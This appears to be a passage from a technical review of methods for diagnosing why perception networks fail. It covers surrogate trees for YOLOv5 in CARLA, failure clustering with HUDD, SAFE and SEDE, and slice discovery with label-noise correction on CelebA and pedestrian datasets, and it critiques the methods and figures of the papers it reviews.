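Once the team was satisfied that it had ruled out the model and the data, it looked for a new input. It expected this input to be unrelated to occlusion or area, since neither separated the results within the leaf. It also kept its two earlier principles for choosing inputs.

The team then examined the frames behind the line at 23 metres. In all of them, the simulator's weather settings had a fog density above zero.

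The table had included fog only as part of "noise variance", together with rain and pixel noise. Merging them can easily create contradictions. Suppose one car is 25 metres away in rain and another is 25 metres away in fog, and both frames have a noise variance of 70%. If YOLOv5 gives the first car a confidence of 0.8 and the second 0.1, the table has two nearly identical rows with opposite results. In the CARLA simulator, rain and fog look similar, but fog also limits how far the camera can see.

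Fog density correlated strongly with noise variance and hardly at all with the other inputs, which Kurzidem and colleagues took as a sign that it was a good candidate for the missing input. They added it as a column and retrained the forest. The new trees had a different structure, so the team looked at all the leaves within the old leaf's limits. The objects now fell into smaller and more uniform groups. The team calls these experiments preliminary and notes that some of the new leaves could still be contradictory.

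The improvement is plausible, since fog does hide distant objects, but the evidence is weak. The team gives no error figure for the surrogate with fog included. An extra column gives a tree more splits to choose from, so its leaves can become more uniform on the training data even if the column is useless. To check whether the improvement is real, the team could compare errors on objects that the forest had not seen and shuffle the fog values at random to see whether the gain disappears.

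The team also did not compare the frames on the line with frames where YOLOv5 succeeded at the same distance. If fog was present in most of those too, finding it in every frame on the line would be little evidence that it was the missing input. The team reports trying only fog, whereas Adee and colleagues, who followed a similar procedure with their Bayesian network, tested three candidates and accepted only one.

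The shape of the line also doesn't fit fog density very well. If fog blocked the view at 23 metres, objects farther away in the same frames should also have had low confidences, and denser fog should have moved the limit closer. Yet the team found the line across nearly all noise levels. CARLA's *Python API reference* lists a separate setting for the distance at which fog begins, which might explain a fixed distance better than density does. The line could also come from a single object that the team recorded many times in the same place.

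### Whether fog was an unknown unknown

Kurzidem and colleagues describe fog density as an unknown unknown of the surrogate, which is true only in the narrow sense that fog density was not one of the forest's inputs. The team already knew about fog and had named it as one of the disturbances that "noise variance" was meant to cover. CARLA also records fog density and rain as separate numbers from 0 to 100, so the information was available until the designers of the table merged the two.

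The team had not known that fog affects the detector differently from other disturbances with the same noise variance. Combining causes that have different effects into one input is probably a common mistake, since any short list of inputs has to combine some things. Engineers who find a contradictory leaf should therefore first try splitting any input that combines several causes.

A factor that nobody had recorded would be harder to find. The team could read the fog density from a file, but with recordings from a real road, an engineer would have to look at the frames and recognise what the failures have in common. This might work for the stop sign washed out by the car's own headlights, because the glare is visible in the image. The engineer would then have to label reflection in thousands of frames before a new tree could test the idea. The engineer would probably miss a cause that people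 cannot see, such as a shift of a few pixels.

It was also almost certain from the start that some input was missing, because four columns cannot describe a street scene. The table omitted the type of object and the direction it faced, for example, and Ponn and colleagues found that both clearly affected whether a detector found an object on real streets. Ruling out the model and the data therefore adds less than it seems to. The contradictory leaf was more valuable, because it led the engineers to a small set of frames worth looking at.

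Simulation also limits what the team can say about its second principle, that another sensor must be able to measure the new input. According to CARLA, the weather settings affect only the colour camera. A simulated lidar would work equally well in clear air and thick fog, so the simulator cannot show whether a real car could measure fog independently of its camera.

### What the method leaves out

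Kurzidem and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not scale well. They resolved one contradictory leaf by hand, but a forest typically contains several. The search was manageable because their table had only four inputs, and they expect it to be harder with many more possibilities.

Each new input also requires rechecking earlier results, as fog did for the equivalence class based on noise variance. A project that adds ten inputs one at a time may have to repeat this work ten times.

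The method also cannot detect factors that do not affect the quantity the surrogate predicts, which here was the softmax confidence. For example, the trees would not reveal a condition that moved a pedestrian's box half a metre to one side without lowering the confidence. The team accepts that such factors may remain hidden and that engineers have to quantify the remaining risk by other means.

A factor that affects the confidence produces a contradictory leaf only if it varies among the objects in that leaf. If all the test frames had been foggy, the low confidences would have looked like an ordinary effect of distance. If fog had occurred only in frames with a noise variance above 80%, the trees would have split on noise and produced uniform leaves with a misleading explanation. If the simulator does not render an effect, such as headlights reflecting off a sign, no analysis of its images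 can reveal it.

Where the method succeeds, the engineers still have to locate the insufficiency in the detector. They now know that YOLOv5 has trouble with fog at certain distances, but not whether its training data contained too few foggy images, whether its design discards faint outlines, or whether the fog removed the object from the image altogether.

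## Clustering the images on which a network fails

Kurzidem and colleagues identified fog by looking at the frames behind one suspicious line in a plot. An engineer with 5,000 failed images cannot study each one that closely, and the relevant property may not be recorded in any table. A group at the University of Luxembourg therefore first groups the failures with an algorithm that compares the images themselves. A surrogate tree also groups test results in its leaves, but only by properties that someone has already listed.

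In all the Luxembourg methods, testers run the network on labelled images and keep the ones it gets wrong. An algorithm groups similar images into what the team calls root cause clusters. An engineer looks at a few images from each cluster and names what they have in common, such as a closed eye. The software then picks new, unlabelled images that resemble the clusters. People label these, and the developers retrain the network with them.

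The name "root cause cluster" is optimistic because the algorithm only finds similar images, and the feature they share may not have caused the failures.

### HUDD: grouping by relevant neurons

Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020) introduced the first of these methods, HUDD, in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*. HUDD compares failures by the neurons that contributed to each wrong answer, on the assumption that failures with the same cause involve the same neurons.

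HUDD measures these contributions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the score of the chosen class and works back through the network one layer at a time. It divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it:

relevance of neuron i = Σₗ (zᵢₗ ÷ Σₘ zₘₗ) × relevance of neuron l

Here l runs over the neurons in the layer above, and m over all the neurons that feed l. In the simplest case, zᵢₗ is the activation of neuron i times the positive weight of its connection to l. If l has a relevance of 0.9 and its two inputs contribute 2 and 1, they receive 0.6 and 0.3. Each layer ends up with a grid of numbers called a heatmap. The input heatmap shows which pixels mattered. The heatmaps of inner layers are harder to interpret, but those layers tend to filter out irrelevant background.

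The clustering then has four steps:

1. For each layer, HUDD rescales the heatmaps to between 0 and 1 and calculates the distance between every pair of failed images. This is the square root of the summed squared differences between their heatmaps.
2. Each image starts as its own cluster. The algorithm repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the variance within clusters.
3. HUDD chooses the number of clusters beyond which further splitting hardly makes them tighter.
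4. It compares the results for all layers and keeps the layer with the tightest clusters.

The comparison in step 4 looks biased towards small layers. In AlexNet, the design behind most of the networks tested, the heatmap has 43,264 entries in the eighth layer and 4,096 in the tenth. The same average difference per entry therefore produces a distance more than three times as large in the eighth layer, and the paper describes no correction for this.

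For retraining, HUDD assigns each new image to the cluster containing the most similar failure, up to a limit per cluster. It then duplicates images from the smaller groups until all groups are the same size, so that a rare kind of failure counts as much as a common one.

### SAFE: grouping by appearance

HUDD needs access to the inside of the network, and companies often buy networks that they cannot modify. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs*, removed this requirement with a method called SAFE:

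1. SAFE passes each failed image through VGG16, a separate network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It records 512 numbers, or features, that describe what the image looks like.
2. Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces these to 256 by keeping the combinations along which the images vary most.
3. The clustering algorithm DBSCAN looks for dense regions. An image is a core point if at least MinPts images lie within a distance ε of it. Core points within reach of one another form a cluster, together with the images at its edge. Everything else is noise.

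SAFE derives ε from the distances between nearest neighbours, then chooses the MinPts value that gives the most compact and best separated clusters. Unlike HUDD's clusters, these can have any shape. SAFE is also faster, taking at most 3.5 minutes to extract features, while HUDD took up to 65 minutes to compute heatmaps.

However, VGG16 plays no part in the failures. SAFE groups images that look alike, and two such images may have failed for different reasons.

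### Results on six networks

Four of the six tasks concern the driver's face and came from IEE, a supplier that develops sensors for car interiors. The networks for the other two tasks used public photographs. Only the traffic-sign network deals with the road, and its images are cropped to the sign.

In both studies, the baselines used random images from the same pool. One baseline retrained the network on all of these images, and the other only on those the network got wrong. The table gives the better of the two baselines from the HUDD study. SAFE's cluster counts are medians of ten runs, except for the landmarks.

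| Task | Clusters (HUDD / SAFE) | Original accuracy | Better baseline | After HUDD | After SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction, eight classes | 16 / 25 | 95.95% | 95.80% | 96.23% | 96.74% |
| Eyes open or closed | 14 / 26 | 88.03% | 92.33% | 94.41% | 96.29% |
| Head pose, nine classes | 17 / 24 | 44.07% | 66.73% | 68.13% | 69.58% |
| Position of 27 facial landmarks | 71 / 64 | 44.99% | 73.83% | 75.23% | 79.17% |
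| Traffic signs | 20 / 9 | 81.65% | 92.73% | 93.03% | 93.47% |
| Eyeglasses worn or not | 14 / 2 | 84.12% | 96.67% | 97.04% | 97.14% |

Most of the improvement came from adding images, however the team chose them. For the landmarks, random images alone added almost 29 points. HUDD beat the better baseline by 0.3 to 2.1 points, and SAFE beat it by 0.5 to 5.3. SAFE's lead was largest for the landmarks, but that comparison is partly unfair because SAFE used 659 newly labelled images, while HUDD and the baselines used 502.

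Both studies also measured final accuracy on the same test set whose failures they had used to choose new images. The networks trained on images chosen to resemble those failures, though not on the failures themselves. The advantage over random selection could be smaller on a fresh test set, and neither study reports results on one.

### How the team judged the clusters

The simulators that produced the IEE images also recorded their settings, such as the angle of the head. The team could therefore check whether the images in a cluster really had something in common:

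reduction in variance = 1 − (variance of a setting within the cluster ÷ its variance over all failed images)

In every HUDD cluster, at least one setting varied less than it did across all the failures. The variation fell by at least 50% in 57% of the clusters for detecting open or closed eyes, and in 96% to 100% of the clusters for the other three tasks. This test is easy to pass for the landmark network, because reduced variation in any one of its 54 settings is enough.

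In a stricter test, the team checked whether the shared setting could plausibly explain the failures. They listed "unsafe" values of the settings where they expected errors, such as a gaze angle on the border between two classes. A cluster passed if one of these settings had at least 50% less variance and an average close to an unsafe value. With HUDD, 13 of 15 gaze clusters passed (the paper elsewhere gives the total as 16), as did 8 of 14 for open or closed eyes and 15 of 17 for head pose. With SAFE, the median pass rates were 86% for gaze, 100% for open or closed eyes and 90% for head pose.

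The criterion for "close" is loose. The borders between gaze classes are 45 degrees apart, and an average counts as close if it lies within a quarter of that distance of a border. Half of all possible angles meet this condition, so a tight cluster of gaze angles at a random position would have an even chance of counting as close.

The clusters that failed the test may be more useful. In two of the head-pose clusters, the people had visible white teeth, which stand out in greyscale and did not appear in the training images. Some of the clusters for open or closed eyes contained thin, almond-shaped eyes. Neither feature was among the simulator's settings, so a surrogate tree built on those settings could not have been used to identify them. This is the best evidence that clustering can help engineers find a factor they had not listed.

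A person still has to work out what the images in a cluster have in common. Attaoui and colleagues asked 19 doctoral students to do this. With five images, 89% answered correctly, compared with 84% for ten and 74% for fifteen, although the differences were not statistically significant. The students chose from a list of descriptions, such as "the eyes are abnormally open", that included the right answer. This is easier than identifying the common feature unprompted. The ground truth was the shared setting, which may not have caused the failures.

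### SEDE: from a cluster to a rule

An engineer may notice that the faces in a cluster are turned to the left but overlook that the light also comes from one side. SEDE, which Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022) present in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events*, uses a simulator to write such conditions down. It starts with HUDD clusters of real photographs, for which no settings exist, and runs three searches for each cluster:

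1. The first generates varied simulator images that belong to the cluster. An image belongs if its heatmap is no farther from the cluster's most central image than the farthest original member.
2. The second looks for an image close to each of these that makes the network fail.
3. The third looks for an image as close as possible to each failure that the network gets right.

A learning algorithm called PART then derives rules that separate failures from successes. In one example, the first rule predicts an error if the head is turned by more than 50.34 degrees. If that rule does not apply, the second predicts a correct answer below 13.34 degrees. Further rules cover tilted heads between those two angles.

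The third search makes SEDE's rules more convincing than a cluster alone. A search might happen to produce only blue-eyed people with their heads turned 45 degrees. If the network gets blue-eyed people right when their heads are turned slightly less, eye colour does not separate the failures from the successes, so the algorithm need not include it in the rule.

In tests on head-pose and landmark networks, the rules identified regions where accuracy fell by up to 80%. Retraining on simulator images from those regions raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points. But the rules can include only what the simulator can vary. If a cluster showed people with visible teeth and the simulator had no setting for teeth, SEDE would have to describe the cluster by head angle or lighting, or fail to find matching images. The definition of cluster membership is also fragile, because a single misplaced photograph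 can greatly enlarge the cluster.

### Planting known causes

Nobody knows every cause of a network's natural failures, so nobody can tell how many causes a method has missed. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, avoided this problem by introducing known causes. They took test images that a network had handled correctly and altered them until it failed. They drew masks, hands, sunglasses or eyeglasses on faces, added noise or blur, darkened or shrank the image, or put an unfamiliar object such as a washing machine on the back seat. Because the network had handled the unaltered image correctly, the alteration must have caused the failure.

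The six networks included the three IEE classifiers for gaze, eyes and head pose, and one for detecting unattended children on the back seat. The other two used real road images, one to predict the steering angle and one to locate cars. Not every alteration could be applied to every network, so there were 29 combinations of network and cause to find.

The team compared 99 pipelines, each combining one of 11 ways of describing an image, one of three compression options (PCA, UMAP or none) and one of three clustering algorithms (K-means, DBSCAN or HDBSCAN). Eight of the descriptions came from four pretrained networks, each used with and without further training on the task. Two came from different kinds of heatmap, and one came from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images.

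A cluster's purity is the largest share of its images that have the same planted cause. For example, a cluster with 18 blurred images and two dark ones has a purity of 90%. A pipeline covers a cause if at least 90% of the images in at least one of its clusters have that cause. The team ignored clusters without any altered images.

A pretrained network without further training, followed by UMAP and DBSCAN, came out best. With VGG16 as the pretrained network, average purity was 94.3% and average coverage 96.7%. ResNet-50 produced slightly purer clusters (94.9%), and Inception-V3 covered every cause. The team explains the result one component at a time:

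- Pretrained networks have learned to recognise a wide range of visual features. Further training on ordinary images of the task makes them forget features that would reveal a planted cause.
- Heatmaps work poorly when a cause affects the whole image. If the network relies on the mouth in one blurred photograph and on the eyes in another, the heatmaps differ and the two images end up in different clusters.
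- UMAP links each image to its nearest neighbours and draws a map, here with only two dimensions, that keeps those neighbours together. This leaves clearer gaps between clusters.
- K-means assigns every image to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, which suits round clusters of similar size. DBSCAN can follow irregular shapes and find small clusters if they are dense enough.

Planting causes this way favours methods that group images by appearance. VGG16 easily picks up a mask or heavy blur, but a small shift in the image can change a detector's output without visibly changing the image. The results were less clear for natural failures: the VGG16 pipeline still covered all the known causes in the three IEE classifiers, but a pipeline using HUDD's heatmaps had purer clusters (92% against 87%). In this test, a cause counted as covered if it was the most common known cause in a cluster,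 even if it accounted for less than 90% of the images. The team also used only failures that matched a cause on its own list, apparently 865 of the 1,580 failures for head pose. It is unknown how well the clusters capture the causes of the other 715.

The best pipeline, VGG16 with UMAP and DBSCAN, also produces many duplicate clusters. It needed 174 clusters to cover 28 causes, about six for each. Attaoui and colleagues calculate that this still saves 91% of the inspection work, assuming that an engineer can take in a whole cluster, played as an animation, as quickly as a single image. If the engineer instead looks at five images per cluster, as in the earlier studies, they inspect up to 870 of the 1,990 altered images, and the saving is closer to 56%.

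### When a cause is rare

To study rare causes, Attaoui and colleagues assembled 60 sets of failures in which the number of images for each planted cause varied at random. They called a cause infrequent if it accounted for less than 18% of the failures in its set, which was the median. Coverage fell for all eight pipelines in this test, of which five are shown here:

| Pipeline | Frequent causes covered | Infrequent causes covered |
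|---|---|---|
| VGG16, UMAP, DBSCAN | 100% | 85% |
| Inception-V3, UMAP, DBSCAN | 99% | 82% |
| ResNet-50, no compression, HDBSCAN | 86% | 66% |
| VGG16, UMAP, K-means | 87% | 46% |
| ResNet-50, UMAP, K-means | 77% | 34% |

The VGG16 pipeline with DBSCAN covered more than 90% of the causes that each accounted for 5% to 20% of the failures. No pipeline did well on causes below 5%. According to the paper's abstract, the good results hold even for causes seen in a small percentage of the failures, but that claim is fair only down to about 5%.

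The reason is that DBSCAN needs a minimum number of similar images, called MinPts, to form a cluster. SAFE's head-pose example used a MinPts of 9, so DBSCAN would label eight similar failures with no others nearby as noise, which SAFE leaves out of the clusters it shows the engineer. Suppose again that one pedestrian in a thousand uses a wheelchair and that the detector misses all of these pedestrians. A test set with 5,000 pedestrians would contain about five such failures, which is too few. One with 20,000 would contain about 20, which might form a cluster if the images were similar enough. More testing therefore helps even if the cause stays equally rare.

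A simpler precaution is to look through the noise by hand. It will contain many odd, unimportant images, but a factor nobody has thought of is quite likely to appear there first.

### Explanations in words

*Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) compares written explanations of failures instead of images. For each failure, software selects frames from before and after the event. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text, then describes the scene and suggests a cause. A language model sorts these explanations into named categories several times, using differently worded instructions, and merges the results. The method flags failures that fit no category as outliers, which is better than discarding them as noise.

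The team first tested the method on robots in kitchens, where experts had already labelled the causes of failure. Another language model judged that the explanations agreed with the experts in 76% of simulated cases and 57% of real ones. The merged categories covered all eight of the experts' categories. The method therefore often explains individual failures wrongly, even when its overall list of causes looks right.

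For driving, the team used 1,500 dashcam videos of collisions and near misses. The cars had human drivers, because no logs of failures by automated vehicles were publicly available. The categories resembled an official US classification of crashes and included rear-end collisions, unsafe lane changes and, more rarely, poor visibility. The team had no expert labels to check individual explanations against. Most of the categories describe types of accident, and a perception engineer cannot tell from "rear-end collision" whether the detector missed the car ahead, or why.

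The categories were useful in other ways. Giving them to a model that detects danger raised its F1 score on 200 driving videos from 54.1% to 71.4%. In a separate experiment, a robot navigating offices failed in 46% of its runs. Retraining it with extra data from the kinds of places where it had failed reduced this to 18%, compared with 34% for the same amount of data collected uniformly. This advantage over untargeted data is much larger than HUDD or SAFE achieved, although the task was different.

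Gupta and colleagues warn that the models may produce plausible but incorrect explanations. Two studies suggest where this could happen in cars. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) found that small models represent even the presence of an object less well as its distance grows. Such a model might miss the same distant pedestrian that the detector missed, and attribute the failure to something else. In *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026), the most frequent error for several systems, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, was misidentifying which way a baby seat faced, at up to 45%. Larger and newer models may well do better, but engineers should test a model on the relevant details before relying on its explanations.

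### From a common feature to a cause

A cause that affects every failure does not form a cluster of its own. IEE's head-pose network, for example, was trained on images of six computer-generated faces and tested on a seventh. Accuracy was 94% on the training images and 44% on the test images, so the unfamiliar face was probably a major reason for the failures. But every failed image showed that face, and clustering can only separate images by their differences. It sorted them mostly by head angle, and 15 of the 17 clusters had a plausible explanation by the study's criteria. An engineer who saw only the clusters might have collected images of more head angles instead of the additional faces the network needed.

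A feature can also be common among the failures because it is common everywhere. If all 40 images in a cluster show a wet road, this is informative when 10% of the test images show one, but hardly informative when 95% do. HUDD and SAFE cannot make this comparison because they cluster only the failures. Domino and Spotlight, two methods for finding weak subgroups, also use the successes. An engineer can make the comparison separately by counting how often the network fails with and without the feature. A stronger check is to reverse the planting experiment, for instance by painting over the teeth in a failed image and running the network again.

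Even a confirmed cause can lie at any of the three levels. One gaze cluster contained eyes looking straight ahead, for which the network had no class. This was a gap in the specification, and more images with the old labels would not have helped. The team attributed other clusters, with gaze angles near the border between two classes, to gaps in the training set. SAFE does not determine the fault automatically. Attaoui and colleagues advise engineers to look first for major problems such as a missing class, then retrain, and change the network itself if accuracy does not improve enough.

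Clustering applies only to failures that someone has recognised. *HUDD* (2022), which describes the software tool, defines the tool's input as test images that the network labels wrongly or on which its error exceeds a set threshold. Identifying either kind requires ground truth. The definition of failure can also exclude important cases. In the 99-pipeline study, an image counted as a failure of the car-locating network if the network reported a car more than 10 pixels from its true position, so an image in which it missed a car would not have counted.

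SAFE uses unlabelled images only at the retraining stage, and only if they resemble a known failure. It is designed to skip images far from every cluster, because its purpose is to improve accuracy on the test set, which its developers assume represents the real world. If the test set contains no wheelchair users, SAFE may not select a picture of one for labelling, even if the network would miss that person.

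## Searching test results for weak subgroups by named attributes

With root cause clusters, an engineer has to compare failures with successes in a separate step. Slice discovery includes this comparison from the start, because it searches all the test results for subgroups, or slices, on which the network does worse than usual. One slice might be occluded pedestrians at night.

The error rate of a slice S is the share of its samples that the network gets wrong:

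ē(S) = (1 ÷ |S|) Σ eᵢ

Here |S| is the number of samples in the slice, and eᵢ is 1 if the network got sample i wrong and 0 otherwise. A slice is weak if its error rate is well above the rate for the whole test set.

A useful slice has a high error rate and is coherent, meaning that its samples share a recognisable property. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao et al., 2025) points out that a high error rate alone is not enough, since a slice made up of all the missed pedestrians would have an error rate of 100% and reveal nothing new. The shared property must also be one that people can put into words. A film crew can look for partly hidden pedestrians in dark clothing, but not for images that merely lie close together in a network's internal representation.

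### Slices from learned features

Several methods find slices without a list of properties. They compare images by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers like the features SAFE takes from VGG16. CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures, also produces embeddings for text, and its embedding of a dog photograph is close to its embedding of the words "a dog".

- *Domino* (2022) presents a method that clusters CLIP embeddings together with the tested network's errors, so that the images in a cluster both look alike and have similar results. The method then looks for phrases that fit the cluster.
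- Spotlight searches the final layers of the tested network itself for regions with many errors. A person has to work out what the images there have in common.
- SVM-FD trains a simple classifier to separate errors from successes in CLIP's embeddings, and also generates a description.

These methods don't require engineers to hypothesize about what might go wrong, so they could find a factor that nobody has listed. However, *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals* (2023), an earlier paper from Gannamaneni's group, argues that using CLIP makes the network under test harder to validate because CLIP is itself a black box.

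### Searching attributes that experts have named

The group now uses CLIP as well, in a program called the Systematic Weakness Detector, but only for simple labelling tasks that people can check. The program works in five steps:

1. Experts list attributes and their possible values, based on the operational design domain. For pedestrians, these include age (young or adult), clothing colour (bright or dark) and occlusion.
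2. The program cuts each pedestrian out of the test images. For each attribute that the dataset does not already record, CLIP picks the value whose wording best fits the picture.
3. People check 60 pictures per value to estimate the label's precision, which here means the share of pictures labelled "young", say, that really show a young person.
4. The program builds a table with one row per pedestrian, containing the labels and whether the detector found that pedestrian.
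5. SliceLine, a search method for tables, scores every value and every pair of values, and ranks the slices.

SliceLine searches a table much like the one used to fit a surrogate tree, but it tries every pair of attributes. It would therefore find two attributes that matter only together, which a greedy tree can overlook. It would still miss a weakness defined by three attributes, because the team limited the search to pairs.

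SliceLine scores a slice S from a test set D as follows:

score = α × (ē(S) − ē(D)) ÷ ē(D) − (1 − α) × (|D| − |S|) ÷ |S|

The first part raises the score of a slice with a high error rate, and the second lowers the score of a small slice. The team set α to 0.95. If a detector misses 5% of all pedestrians, a slice with 20% of the pedestrians and a miss rate of 15% scores 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 4 = 1.7. A slice with 2% of the pedestrians and a miss rate of 20% scores 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 49 = 0.4, so it ranks lower despite its higher miss rate.

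Rare groups score very low under this rule. If one pedestrian in a thousand uses a wheelchair and the detector misses all of them, their slice scores 0.95 × 19 − 0.05 × 999, or about −32. SliceLine would skip the slice anyway, because the team set the minimum size at 1% of the data. Experts who have named wheelchair use as an attribute should therefore calculate the miss rate for wheelchair users directly instead of relying on the ranking.

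### Correcting for wrong labels

CLIP assigns some wrong labels, particularly to pedestrians who are poorly lit, partly hidden or far away. These errors mix the slices and make a weak one look stronger than it is.

Suppose CLIP has labelled people as wearing a hat or not. The label "hat" is right 60% of the time and the label "no hat" 95% of the time. The tested network has an error rate of 0.33 on people labelled "hat" and 0.05 on the others. Let a be its true error rate on people with hats and b its true error rate on people without. Each observed rate is a mixture of the two:

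0.33 = 0.60a + 0.40b

0.05 = 0.05a + 0.95b

Solving for a gives the correction that the program uses:

a = [q₀x₁ − (1 − q₁)x₀] ÷ (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

Here x₁ and x₀ are the observed error rates for the labels "hat" and "no hat", and q₁ and q₀ are the precisions of those labels. With the numbers above, a = (0.95 × 0.33 − 0.40 × 0.05) ÷ 0.55 = 0.2935 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.53. The network fails on more than half of the people with hats. The uncorrected figure of 0.33 was too low because two in five people labelled "hat" had no hat.

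If the two precisions add up to 1, the denominator is zero. In that case a person labelled "hat" is no more likely to be wearing one than a person labelled "no hat", so the labels are useless. The program discards slices whose denominator is close to zero.

The calculation assumes that the tested network fails equally often on people with hats whether or not CLIP labelled them correctly, and likewise on people without hats. This is doubtful, since a picture that one network gets wrong may well be hard for another. Suppose big hairstyles look like hats to CLIP and also cause errors in the tested network, so that its error rate is 0.2 higher on hatless people with the wrong label than on other hatless people. The same observations then imply a true error rate of about 0.40 for people with hats, not 0.53.

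Gannamaneni and colleagues found that the assumption does not always hold. Their full formula, derived from Bayes' theorem, has extra terms for the dependence, but the program leaves them out because estimating them would take a lot of hand labelling. The program runs the search once with the observed error rates and once with the corrected ones, then merges the two lists.

### Tests with known answers

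To see how much label noise the method can tolerate, the team generated a table of 200,000 samples with nine yes-or-no attributes, four of them rare. They raised the error rates for chosen attributes, which made about 30 of the 162 possible slices weak. They then added labels of good, medium or bad quality, with 100 runs for each quality level.

When label precision was above 80%, the search found practically the same slices with or without the correction. When precision was 10% to 40%, the uncorrected search found only a few of the weak slices, while the merged list contained most of them but also more false alarms.

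The bad labels were an odd test because they were usually worse than chance. According to the paper's appendix, the team drew the labels' accuracy from a range of 10% to 40% for one value and 30% to 60% for the other, so the two never add up to more than 100%. A correction can exploit consistently wrong labels by reversing them, but no formula could recover a slice from labels that carry no information.

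The second test used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces that people have labelled for 40 attributes. The image classifier being tested, ViT-B-16, had to recognise that each photograph shows a person, and did so for 94.44% of them. It classified many of the others as "artifact", probably because it took a hat to be the main object.

The program's seven highest-ranked slices all involved hats. Four of them show how the estimates compare with error rates based on the human annotations:

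| Slice | Observed error | Corrected error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hat, female | 38% | 61% | 69% |
| Hat, young | 34% | 54% | 50% |
| Hat, not smiling | 36% | 60% | 45% |
| Hat, no beard | 33% | 69% | 51% |

Across the seven slices, the correction reduced the average discrepancy from about 16 percentage points to 10. The observed rates were too low for all seven, and the corrected rates were too high for six. The team prefers overestimates for safety reasons, which is reasonable as long as engineers do not treat the corrected rates as accurate.

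The correction made less difference to which slices the program found. The uncorrected search ranked the same seven slices second to eighth. Its top slice was people with hats and pale skin. CLIP is poor at recognising pale skin, and the correction rejected that slice as invalid.

### A slice with 64% of the misses

Gannamaneni and colleagues also ran the three methods based on learned features on CelebA. These are the top slices that each one returned:

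| Method | Images | Error rate | Share of all misses | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 11,726 | 62% | 64% | Four phrases, including "a photo of the vocalist person" |
| Spotlight | 4,050 | 92% | 33% | None |
| SVM-FD | 2,642 | 43% | 24% | "a photo of a person wearing a hat" |

(The last share looks too high. The size and error rate of SVM-FD's slice imply about 10%.)

The team doubts that a single property explains 64% of a network's misses, and suspects that Domino prioritized collecting errors over coherence. A slice with a large share of the misses can still be easy to describe. By the true labels, people who wear hats and are not bald account for about 38% of all misses.

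Domino's slice is hard to act on because it is unclear what defines it. Its other descriptions mention a band, a choreographer and an author. An engineer might collect more photographs of singers, but if hats cause the misses, those photographs will help only to the extent that the singers wear hats. The classifier also got 38% of the images in the slice right, and the description doesn't indicate how these differ from the misclassified ones.

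SVM-FD did name the hat. It missed that the problem is worse for women, but an engineer could still have started from its description.

The team also found that these slices overlapped little with the five weakest slices by the true labels. The overlap, measured like IoU, was between 0.11 and 0.32. This comparison puts Domino at a disadvantage because its slice is so large that its overlap with the 2,947 women in hats could not exceed 0.25 even if it contained all of them. The true slices also cover only the nine attributes on the team's list, so a method that found a real weakness outside that list would have scored lower for it.

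### Whether people draw the right conclusion

Domino looks better in a study with human participants. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students slices from Domino, from a similar method called PlaneSpot, or from a random selection of misses. The students did not know the source of each slice. For each one, they saw 20 images and described a group on which they thought the network did badly, such as broccoli on pizza.

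The researchers then collected images that fitted each description and measured the network's accuracy on them. A description counted as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the object in general. They found enough images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions:

| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random misses | 35% |

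Only Domino's advantage over random misses was statistically significant. Even with Domino, more than a quarter of the descriptions were wrong, and a team that acted on those wrong descriptions would have collected the wrong data.

Students' descriptions were no more reliable for slices that looked coherent. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted a description, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all slices from the two methods. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms, which search for errors, select a group's failures and omit its successes. For example, a detector may miss 10% of pedestrians with umbrellas and 10% of everyone else. If the algorithm returns 20 missed pedestrians with umbrellas, almost anyone would wrongly conclude that umbrellas make the detector more likely to miss pedestrians.

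Readers also disagreed with one another. Three students described each slice. They all described the same group for only 25% of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, and they described three different groups for 30%. The students were not experts on the task, and engineers who know their own detector might agree more often. But the engineers would still have to check each description against more images, and those images would need labels for the property described.

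### Pedestrians in driving datasets

The Systematic Weakness Detector provides those labels in advance. Gannamaneni and colleagues applied it to three networks that find pedestrians, two on roads and one on railways. They first excluded pedestrians who appeared very small, because CLIP and human checkers could not label them reliably and because size would otherwise have dominated the results. The findings therefore do not cover the distant pedestrians whom detectors miss most often.

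| Dataset | Network | Overall error | Weakest of the top five slices | Corrected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K (road) | Faster R-CNN | 5.7% | Not blurry, occluded | 22.1% |
| Cityscapes (road) | SETR | 1.5% | Adult, dark skin | 10.5% |
| RailSem19 (railway) | Panoptic-FCN | 64.4% | Young, dark skin | 100% |

All of the top five BDD100K slices contain "not blurry", more likely because CLIP's blur labels are unreliable than because the detector has more trouble with sharp pictures than with blurred ones. When people checked a sample of pictures, the label "not blurry" was right for only 48% and "blurry" for 71%. The denominator in the correction is therefore only 0.19, and dividing by it magnifies small differences. For instance, observed error rates of 7% for "not blurry" and 5% for "blurry" would become a corrected rate of 12.5% for sharp pictures. The occlusion half of the slice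 is more credible because it comes from the dataset's own annotations.

The railway figure of 100% is also suspect. The paper lists the slice's error as 46 percentage points above average, which would put it at about 110%. The program presumably capped this impossible value at 100%. CLIP's label "young" had a precision of only 42% on that dataset.

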